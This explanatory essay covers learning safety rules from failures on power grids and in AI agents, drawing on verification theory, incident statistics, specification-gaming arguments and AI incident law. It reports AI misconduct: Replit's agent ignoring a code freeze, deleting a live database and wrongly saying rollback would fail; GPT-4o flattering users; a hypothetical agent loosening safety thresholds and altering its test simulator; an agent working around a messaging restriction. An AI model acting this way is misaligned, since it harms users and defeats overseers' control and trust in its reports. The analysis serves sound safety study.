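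Suppose a power line is safe up to 600 megawatts, and the candidate rules are flow limits of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. The learner always proposes the highest remaining limit. It starts with 1,000, and the oracle returns a flow of 1,000 as a counterexample. The learner then tries 900, 800 and 700, gets a counterexample each time, and stops at 600. If the oracle had first returned the smallest failing flow on the list, 700, one counterexample would have been enough, because a failure at 700 rules out every limit of 700 or more.

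If the set of candidates is finite and contains a correct one, the loop must end, because each counterexample permanently removes at least one candidate. With infinitely many candidates, it may run forever. Suppose the limit can be any number and each counterexample lies halfway between the current limit and 600. Starting from 1000, the limit falls to 800, 700, 650 and so on without ever reaching 600. This does little harm here, because after ten rounds the limit is less than half a megawatt too high. A general program can still be badly wrong after many rounds, because two programs can agree on every past case and behave completely differently on the next one.

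The number of counterexamples needed depends on how the candidate rules relate to one another. Jha and Seshia connect it to the teaching dimension, which is the number of labelled examples it takes to single out even the hardest rule in the set. For the flow limits, two examples are enough, one showing that 600 is safe and one showing that 700 is not. If each of 20 unrelated actions may be allowed or banned, there are more than a million possible rules, and singling one out takes all 20 verdicts. People who write a separate ban after each accident face this larger problem. The N-1 criterion makes the grid more like the flow-limit example, because one general statement covers every line.

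An accident investigator is a much weaker oracle than the one assumed in the proofs, which always answers correctly and can confirm that a candidate rule has no failures left. The investigator gets a counterexample only when something goes wrong on the grid, and a year without accidents does not confirm that the rule is free of failures. Accidents also cannot show that a rule is too strict. If the limit is 400 megawatts and 600 would be safe, no accident will reveal that the limit could be higher.

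Jha and Seshia also studied an oracle whose counterexamples are never larger than the valid examples the learner has already seen. Even with unlimited memory, a learner can learn fewer kinds of program with this oracle than with an unrestricted one. Grid operators are similarly limited, because they can't learn what happens at 700 megawatts from the record of a line that has never carried more than 500.

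### Hazards that the rule has no word for

Wind cools a power line, which lets it carry more power. Suppose a line can carry 600 megawatts on a windy day and 400 on a calm one, but the rules can refer only to flow, not to wind. Before long, the record contains a safe windy day and a failure on a calm day, both at 500 megawatts. No flow limit can allow the first and prevent the second. A limit of 400 prevents the failure but leaves 200 megawatts of capacity unused on windy days, while any higher limit allows failures on calm days.

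If two situations are the same in every quantity that a rule may use, the rule has to treat them alike. If only one of them is dangerous, every possible rule gets one of them wrong. Further counterexamples don't help until someone adds the missing quantity, as engineers had to do several times on the grid. The synthesis loop cannot add it, even when it runs out of candidate rules. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent tool for revising AI agents' safety rules that has the same limit, because it relies on a fixed library of 16 to 24 conditions for each domain.

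A contradictory record is at least a useful warning. When the same recorded conditions lead to a safe day one time and a failure another, either chance or something unrecorded made the difference. But investigators will notice the contradiction only if they also have data on safe days.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose each run of a controller has the same chance $p$ of failing, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time:

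$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for any $n$ above 30, as a caution against reading too much into a complication rate of zero. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million clean runs.

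A dispatch program that runs every five minutes runs 105,120 times a year. A year without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 35,000 runs, which still allows three failures in the following year.

The runs are not independent either, because the grid at 2:05 is nearly the same as at 2:00. If the danger depends on something that stays fixed all year, such as a device setting, the whole year counts as one trial. With $n=1$ the exact bound is 95 percent, so the clean year provides almost no evidence about that danger.

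The Beck relays had been at their new setting for more than 1,000 days when one of them started the 1965 blackout. If they had caused no trouble on any of those days, the formula would have put the daily risk below 0.3 percent. That estimate would have been useless, even with correct arithmetic, because flows were growing towards the setting and the earlier days did not represent the later ones. Comparing the flow with the setting would have been far more informative.

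*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that analysts should openly build prior knowledge of this kind into the estimate. After 100 clean runs, one standard formula meant to represent ignorance gives an expected failure rate of about 1 percent, and another gives half that. The article also warns that a deliberately pessimistic bound can lead to a poor decision when someone uses it later. For example, an operator who treated 3/n as the actual risk of every untested line might spend money on lines that a simple calculation would show to be safe.

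### How often the next incident will be of a new kind

Once there have been some incidents, statisticians can estimate how many of the future ones will be unlike anything on record. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is

$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of incidents and $N_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If there have been 40 incidents and 12 types occurred once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about $12/40$, or 30 percent.

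To see why, we can remove each incident from the record in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 39. The type is missing exactly when it occurred only once, which is true for 12 of the 40 incidents. The estimate is therefore right on average for a record of 39 incidents. For a record of 40, it is too high on average by at most 2.5 percentage points (1/40).

The estimate depends on how investigators sort incidents into types. It is 100 percent if the reports are detailed enough that every incident is its own type, and zero if investigators file everything under "equipment failure". In the example, counting two of the 12 rare incidents as the same type would lower the estimate from 30 to 25 percent.

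*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) emphasises that small records also make the estimate unstable. In its worked example, an AI model answers the same question 15 times. The answers fall into six groups, three of which contain only one answer, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20 percent. The assumed true figure was 21 percent, so the estimate was close, but one more or one fewer group with a single answer would have moved it by almost 7 points. The paper proposes pulling the estimate towards one half when single observations dominate. This is a reasonable way to express doubt, though it adds no information about the missing types.

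A larger sample reduces an estimate's error in percentage points more reliably than its error as a ratio. According to *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011), the estimate and the true share both stay close to their averages, so the difference between them is usually small in a large sample. The ratio between them can still be far from 1, and a safety engineer often cares about the ratio, since a chance of one in 1,000 and a chance of one in 100,000 call for different precautions. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator gets this ratio right for every possible distribution, however much data it has. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) explains that Good-Turing does get it right if the probabilities of rare types decline in a suitably regular way. Few incident records are long enough to check whether they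 do.

All these results assume that incidents are independent draws from one fixed population, but failure-driven specification is meant to change the population. Suppose a system has ten hazards, each of which causes one incident a year on average, and engineers remove each hazard completely after its first incident, so no type occurs twice. After ten incidents, $N_1$ and $n$ are both 10, so the estimate is 100 percent, although no hazards are left. The estimate also doesn't reflect the improvement along the way, because it gives the share of incidents that are new, not how many incidents will occur.

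New equipment, by contrast, can cause failures that no calculation from an earlier record could have included. Data centres that disconnect themselves are an example. The 3/n bound has the same problem when a new version of a controller replaces the old one. The count of clean runs should restart from zero unless there is good reason to think that the new version fails in the same way as the old one.

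Neither formula measures severity. If 30 percent of incidents are of new types, those incidents could cause a tiny part of the damage or nearly all of it.

### Banning one harmful option at a time

Rules can also change what a controller does, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. It can buy $A$ megawatts from one remote plant at \$20 per megawatt-hour and $B$ from another at \$21, and a plant in the town supplies the rest at \$30. Each remote plant has its own line, which can safely carry 40 megawatts, but nobody has entered either limit in the dispatch program.

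| Constraints | $A$ (MW) | $B$ (MW) | In town (MW) | Cost per hour | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | \$2,000 | 60 MW on line A |
| $A\le 40$ | 40 | 60 | 0 | \$2,060 | 20 MW on line B |
| $A\le 40$ and $B\le 40$ | 40 | 40 | 20 | \$2,240 | None |

Line A fails, investigators find the overload, and someone adds the first constraint. The program then switches to the next cheapest option, which overloads line B. Line B had never failed before because it had never carried anything, so the 3/n bound would have been useless for it, no matter how many years without failure went into the calculation.

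The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. In the table, the objective contains only cost, and the program pushes the flow on each line as far as demand allows.

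Russell's "often" matters, because an objective with a modest target might seem to give less reason for extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a program that must keep a factory's output $v$ at 15 and receives a score of $-(v-15)^2$. Its expected score is

$$-\operatorname{Var}(v)-\left(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\right)^2.$$

A factory that averages exactly 15 with a variance of 4 scores −4. Reducing the variance to 1, perhaps by building spare capacity, raises the score to −1. The program can therefore raise its score by controlling anything that might disturb production, which the essay extends to suppliers and eventually to people who get in the way. The algebra is correct, but the program is limited by the actions available to it, which might include only adjusting the speed of a conveyor belt.

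Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, called the pattern of repeated bans the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a thought experiment in which programmers build an AI to make people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts planning research into a new one. After a broader ban, it considers paying humans to administer the heroin. Each new plan is similar to the last one, changed just enough to avoid the latest penalty.

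Yudkowsky's argument depends on three conditions. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or search in some other way that can find a substitute for whatever people block. There must be too many possible substitutes for people to describe them all. And the AI must lack a complete and exact definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square is equivalent to the centre. The real world usually meets it, and so does tax law, where people who lose one loophole often find a similar one. Yudkowsky suggests letting an AI use only approved kinds of strategy, instead of letting it use any kind that isn't on a list of banned ones.

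A commenter on the page largely agreed with the reasoning but doubted its importance. The commenter wrote that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed", so sensible designers would build something else. Yudkowsky expected the alternatives to turn out to maximise something too, once their designs were worked out in detail. The commenter's objection is reasonable for designers who start again from a better principle. It is less reassuring about organisations that add a rule after each incident, because the penalties in the thought experiment accumulated in the same way.

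### When an incomplete objective makes things worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In their model, a person wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only $J<L$ of these attributes, and the robot optimises it as far as possible.

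One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the objective. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happened with every other pair of attributes they tried.

A version with two attributes can be worked out by hand. Let $a$ be revenue, starting from zero, and $w$ well-being. The total value is $a+w$, and resources require

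$$w\le 10-\frac{a^2}{10}.$$

The robot's objective is $a$ alone.

| Revenue $a$ | Well-being $w$ | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The paper's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some point, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. If well-being cannot fall below 0, the robot stops at the third row, where the total is the same as at the start. If well-being can fall to −80, the robot stops at a total of −50.

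The main theorem has two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set.) Second, at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, fully optimising any incomplete objective pushes the total value down to any chosen level or below it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that without the first condition the guarantee of harm fails. The theorem is more useful than a warning that bad outcomes are possible, because a designer can ask whether a particular system meets the conditions.

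In the next version of the model, the person can change the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, the person gets the best guaranteed result by switching it off at once, since it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. The results improve if the robot gives up attributes missing from its objective only as far as that objective requires. In that case, the person should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the value gained per unit of resource used. Each step is an improvement as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the updates.

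In the example, the sensitivity of revenue is $5/a$ and that of well-being is 1. Revenue is worth pursuing until $a$ reaches 5, where the two sensitivities are equal and the total is at its maximum of 12.5. If the robot raises $a$ by 1 each day, a person who checks daily can stop it at 5, but one who checks monthly will find that the total has fallen to −50.

Updating the objective therefore works in theory, but the person has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those left out of the objective. Updating helps when the objective is incomplete because a full one would be too long or take too much work to write, but not when nobody has thought of the missing attribute. The person must also remain able to change the objective, and a capable robot might interfere with that.

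Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a robot that holds constant every attribute missing from its objective. Any gain in its objective is then a real gain, and combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible state. They acknowledged that it is hard to make a robot preserve many things that nobody has listed.

### Known physics and open-ended search

A dispatch program does move to the next unlisted option, as the town's two lines show, but this process ends. The program can choose only each plant's output, between a minimum and a maximum, and the grid has a finite number of lines, so engineers can write the N-1 constraints for all of them beforehand. The bounds on output also limit the damage the program can do. Even a total blackout, terrible as it is, falls short of the theorem's unlimited loss of value.

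The problem of missing terms applies fully to a dispatch program, because known equations can't account for a quantity that nobody put into them. The statistical estimates don't depend on how capable the controller is, and they fail for any system whose equipment or use keeps changing.

A more capable controller on the same grid would be harder to constrain with rules drawn from past failures. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains a utility's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. People could ban both actions once they had seen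 them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

They support this with a lower bound on how many bits of information about people's preferences a safe, fixed objective must contain:

$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right].$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable average value, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, and the much smaller $q$ is roughly the value from optimising an arbitrary objective. $p$ is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tried. With $v=0.5$ and $q=0.01$, the bracket is about 2.3. If $p$ is one in 1,000, the objective needs at least 2,300 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

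That is a lot to specify by hand but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect their software agent to need far more, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, but nobody has measured $p$ or $q$ for a real system. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets outcomes within a group share a value but assumes no connection between groups. General rules such as the N-1 criterion let grid engineers do much better than either assumption allows. It is much less clear whether similar rules exist for an agent that can rewrite software.

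The bound applies to an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and optimises without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also proved that an agent kept close to a harmless default policy can outperform that default even when its objective contains very little information. A dispatch program has this kind of restraint built in, because it can set a plant's output but cannot change a relay threshold or edit the simulator that tests it.

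## AI agents whose rules are revised after incidents

Companies that run AI agents already write rules after failures, much faster than grid regulators do. Replit, which sells a coding agent, began changing its product within days of an incident in July 2025, whereas the binding rule on trees near power lines took 46 months. But Replit's changes applied only to Replit, and no outside body was responsible for investigating the incident.

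### A deleted database at Replit

Replit's agent builds and runs web applications from written instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was 
testing it over 12 days when it deleted the database behind his live application. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. By SaaStr's count, the agent changed code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. The test and live versions of the application also shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, so a command issued during development could destroy live data.

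The agent's account of the damage was wrong too. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. An investigator who relied on the agent's explanation would have recorded the data as permanently lost.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on July 20 that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company started separating test databases from live ones, which Masad said would prevent the failure "categorically", according to The Stack. It also improved its rollback system and developed a mode that lets the agent plan without changing the code. On August 1, Replit (2025) gave the agent access to the company's documentation, which might help it answer questions about recovery correctly, and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart.

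The separation of the test and live databases started as a beta release, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot change it. Unlike the freeze, this limit holds whatever the agent plans or writes. Changes to the structure of the test database reach the live one only when the user publishes, after a step that flags possible data loss and waits for approval.

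Older applications got the fix later, as existing airliners did with TCAS. Some may still use one database for both purposes. Copies of some older applications also shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

Separating test data from live data was already ordinary practice in software engineering, so Replit could have known the rule before the deletion. NDTV reported that Masad promised a post-mortem, a written analysis of what had gone wrong, but Replit does not appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore know what the company changed, but not whether the agent had damaged or nearly damaged other users' databases.

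### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of a failure that April. The software developer Willison (2025) compared the account to a good post-mortem of an outage. The failure involved ChatGPT, which is a chatbot and not strictly an agent, but companies train and test the models inside agents in much the same way.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. It began withdrawing the update on Monday and finished in about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according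 to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In one stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

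The company did not publish the weights of its signals, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Let $m$ be an answer's score on the main signal, $u$ its score for user approval, and $w$ the weight of the main signal:

$$\text{reward}=w\,m+(1-w)\,u.$$

Suppose an honest answer scores $m=0.8$ and $u=0.5$, while a flattering one scores $m=0.6$ and $u=0.9$. With $w$ at 0.8, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ falls below two thirds, and at $w=0.5$ it leads by 0.75 to 0.65. This kind of training makes the model trade off honesty against approval, and a change to one signal can unintentionally shift the balance.

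OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on it. But none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

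Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or hallucination (stating false things as fact), even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and user ratings are good. This commitment covers far more than sycophancy, the failure that prompted it. But OpenAI still makes the decision, although it wants to release the model, and it gave no threshold at which a problem would block a launch, so outsiders can't check the commitment. The Federal Power Commission's 1965 request for "heavy weighting" of security had the same weakness.

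### What people who build agents do

Some developers put off safeguards even though they know something will probably go wrong. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations, then surveyed 80 practitioners. One interviewee said that everyone knew the danger, but "we run with our eyes closed and deal with problems when they occur".

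The interviewees had seen serious problems. In one production system, an agent worked for nearly an hour until it got past a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another agent started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of room for their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by narrowing an agent's permissions or requiring a person to approve certain actions. In the survey, 80.8 percent of respondents rated this effective. Replit had reached the same conclusion about its live databases.

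Teams also record recurring pitfalls in files of project rules that the agent reads, a practice that 83.8 percent of respondents rated as effective. This is failure-driven specification, usually on the scale of a single project. Some teams store these files with the code so that every revision is recorded. The rules can become outdated when the provider replaces the underlying model, because a workaround for the old model's weakness may limit the new one without helping it.

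It is also hard to tell whether a new rule has worked. One interviewee described running the same agent twice, with the same model and settings, and getting different scores. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 percent of runs and a team adds a rule that does nothing. The chance that the next ten runs will all be clean is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. The team would need 29 clean runs in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent, but interviewees complained that running full tests after every change costs too much.

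The study relies on builders' descriptions of their own work, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. It doesn't give the share of teams that postpone safeguards, so the habit described in the quotation about closed eyes may be common or limited to a few teams.

### AIR, which writes a rule after each incident

Researchers have started to automate the step from incident to rule. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that runs inside an agent's loop of planning, acting and observing. People first write incident rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, the harm to look for, and a remedy.

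In one of their examples, an agent that is tidying up a project copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR then works through five steps:

1. The agent has just run code, which triggers the rule about copied files.
2. The agent's language model compares the rule's description with the state of the folder and the latest actions, and concludes that an incident has occurred.
3. The agent deletes the copy, checks that no other sensitive files are exposed, and abandons the original task.
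4. The model writes a guardrail rule, which blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.
5. On later tasks, the model checks each plan against the guardrail rules before the agent acts.

The new rule is broader than the incident, because it also blocks copies of harmless system files.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5, using risky tasks from existing safety benchmarks. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or failed to carry them out.

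| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Followed by an effective new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 535 |
| Controls a simulated household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 | 138 |
| Uses a web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 |

Writing a new rule took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the agent. AIR's checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44 percent longer.

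In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, the agent could not undo what it had done, so AIR could only try to prevent a repeat.

AIR flagged none of 85 safe tasks as incidents, but a test that small still allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 percent by the 3/n formula. The agent completed only 8 of the 35 browser tasks in the set, so some may have ended before anything could set off an alarm. None of the 85 tasks involved coding, and the test did not measure how often the new guardrail rules would block a harmless plan.

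AIR uses the same model to act, judge whether its action did harm, repair the damage and write the rule. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less reliable on complex tasks, and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person. When they removed the remedies that people had written in advance and left the agent to work out its own, the share of successful repairs fell from 92 to 81 percent for the robot and from 98 to 77 percent for the browser.

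### AutoSpec, which revises rules that experts wrote

AutoSpec, a system by Ma and colleagues, starts with rules written by experts and revises them using traces, or records of agent sessions, that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Because it learns from both safe and unsafe traces, it can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The method is a form of counterexample-guided synthesis.

In each round, AutoSpec finds the traces that the current rules misclassify. A logic-learning program then looks for the simplest combination of conditions that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms. AutoSpec uses these conditions to build candidate edits, which can add or remove a condition in a rule, add an exception, or create another rule. It scores every candidate on the labelled traces and keeps the best. It stops when no candidate improves the score, the score reaches a target, or it reaches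 the limit on rounds.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a rule that flags every network call. It flags nine safe scripts, all belonging to package managers, which download software components. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses one script that reads passwords and contacts an outside server, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for that combination.

The main score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe traces that the rules catch:

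$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The researchers used 191 traces from coding agents and 100 from simulated household robots. The experts' coding rules produced 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe trace. AutoSpec's revised rules produced two false alarms and missed none, raising F1 from 0.70 to 0.98. The experts' robot rules missed 35 of 52 unsafe traces. After AutoSpec revised them, they missed three and produced four false alarms, and F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.93. Each revision took at most 21 seconds on a laptop.

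AutoSpec would probably score lower than this on new traces. Ma and colleagues present the scores as results on traces that AutoSpec had not learned from, but the robot figures count all 52 unsafe traces in the data. For the coding traces, the other methods' results imply that the test included 38 unsafe traces, but AutoSpec's two false alarms and stated precision of 0.96 imply 48. The safe coding traces may also have been easier to tell from the unsafe ones because a language model wrote them under instructions to avoid the conditions that security rules check for.

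A separate test gives a better estimate of how the rules handle new cases. The researchers set aside a random 30 percent of the traces and let AutoSpec learn from the rest. On the traces set aside, the rules had an F1 of 0.96 for coding and 0.84 for robots. For robots, they missed about one danger in nine, and one alarm in five was false.

AutoSpec's rules are easy to inspect. Ten practitioners compared them with explanations from a language model that had classified the same traces. On a five-point scale for ease of modification, they rated the rules 4.8 and the language model 2.7. Rules that are easy to modify would help a company that has to remove an outdated one years later.

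### Neither system met a new kind of failure

In tests, both systems have handled variations on failures already in their data. In a further test of AIR, Xiao and colleagues ran the same 250 tasks three times, keeping the guardrail rules from one round to the next. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the robot, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. Nine rules were enough for the coding agent, so each rule covered several incidents. Because the tasks were the same in every round, these results don't show whether the rules would prevent incidents in new tasks.

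AIR also depends on people to describe each kind of incident before it happens. If no rule describes a harm, AIR does not detect it and writes no guardrail against it. Xiao and colleagues wrote their incident rules from the benchmarks' lists of risks, and they note that a qualitatively different risk usually needs another rule.

AutoSpec's random split had a similar limitation. The unsafe coding traces came from 25 risk categories, with at most four traces in each. A category with four traces would be missing from the training data only if all four fell into the held-back 30 percent, and the chance of that was about $0.3^4$, or 0.8 percent. Nearly every risk category in the test had therefore appeared in the training data.

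A harder test would hold back whole categories, for example by letting the system learn from 24 and testing it on the 25th. Neither paper reports such a test. The existing results support using these tools to maintain rules against known hazards, which is useful work that companies now do by hand. They provide little evidence of how the tools would handle a new kind of incident.

### Who investigates, and who sees the findings

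After a serious blackout, staff of FERC, NERC and its regional bodies investigate, and their findings can lead to a standard that every utility must follow. When an AI agent fails, the company usually investigates itself and decides how much to publish. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw their cases largely from press reports, and their editors cannot require a company to hand over its logs.

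Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report critical safety incidents. Under the text on Counsel Stack, they have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report incidents.

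The definition of such an incident is narrow. According to the law firm O'Melveny, it covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Neither Replit's deleted database nor OpenAI's flattering update appears to qualify. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators had limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. That excludes many near misses, the kind of event that proved so useful for improving TCAS.

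Few people will see the reports. Developers file them confidentially through a state cybersecurity centre, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must review them and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. Its first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, so it may show how many incidents occurred without the details another company would need to check its own systems. Companies may report more frankly when reports are confidential, and some details could help attackers if published, but confidentiality can also weaken oversight, as it did at NERC before 2007.

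SB 53's reporting section doesn't require anyone to find the cause of an incident or write a rule in response. The California Department of Technology collects comments for a yearly review of the law's definitions, but those definitions concern which models and developers the law covers, not what a developer must do to prevent a repeat.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closer to the grid's arrangement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state can fine them up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips. The office will also publish annual reports on AI safety risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance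 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's authority to make and enforce rules as broad.

| | US grid | California | New York, from January 2027 | Replit and OpenAI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a failure | FERC, NERC and regional staff | A state office reviews the developer's report | A new state office receives the developer's report | The company itself |
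| Who sees the findings | The public, in most major cases | State officials, with an anonymised yearly summary for the legislature | The office, which publishes a yearly report on risks | Whoever reads what the company publishes |
| Who can turn them into a shared rule | NERC drafts it and FERC approves it | The legislature | The new office, within the limits of the act | Nobody, as each change applies to one company |

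New York's office could turn incident reports into rules for every developer the act covers, but it may not receive enough information to do so. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists four things a report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California requires the same four. They are enough to alert regulators to an incident, but finding its cause takes far more detailed records, as it did after the 2003 blackout.

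Many companies that build agents may also fall outside both laws, which cover the developers of frontier models. Lyu and colleagues found that few organisations considered training their own foundation model and most teams started with an existing one. If such a company's agent deletes a customer's database, neither state is likely to receive a report.

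## Whether learning from failure is enough for AI agents

When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Lemkin recovered the data and the company changed its product. Some failures don't allow recovery. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), calls a risk endurable if people can recover from the damage or cope with it, and terminal if it destroys or permanently cripples its victims. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. People who want to govern AI agents by trial and error mostly have endurable failures in mind, while their critics worry about terminal ones. The two sides also disagree about whether small failures would give warning of a large one.

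### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Its chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* compares anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared. Banning a drug is an example of anticipation, while an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases provides resilience. Wildavsky thought anticipation was better only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". If each of these five conditions independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

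Rules written in advance can also keep people from trying a technology and discovering its benefits, and accident reports don't record that loss. Wildavsky therefore judged policies by their net benefit and wanted people to "sample the unknown in small doses". Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepted much of this but objected that Wildavsky paid little attention to who benefits and who is harmed. That objection applies to AI agents, because the developer learns from an agent's mistake while a customer may lose data.

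The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think precautionary rules suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to establish before people use it. For example, a law that labels all AI in insurance as high-risk would treat software that reads scanned forms like software that decides claims. They also expect dangerous systems to fail in minor jobs first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

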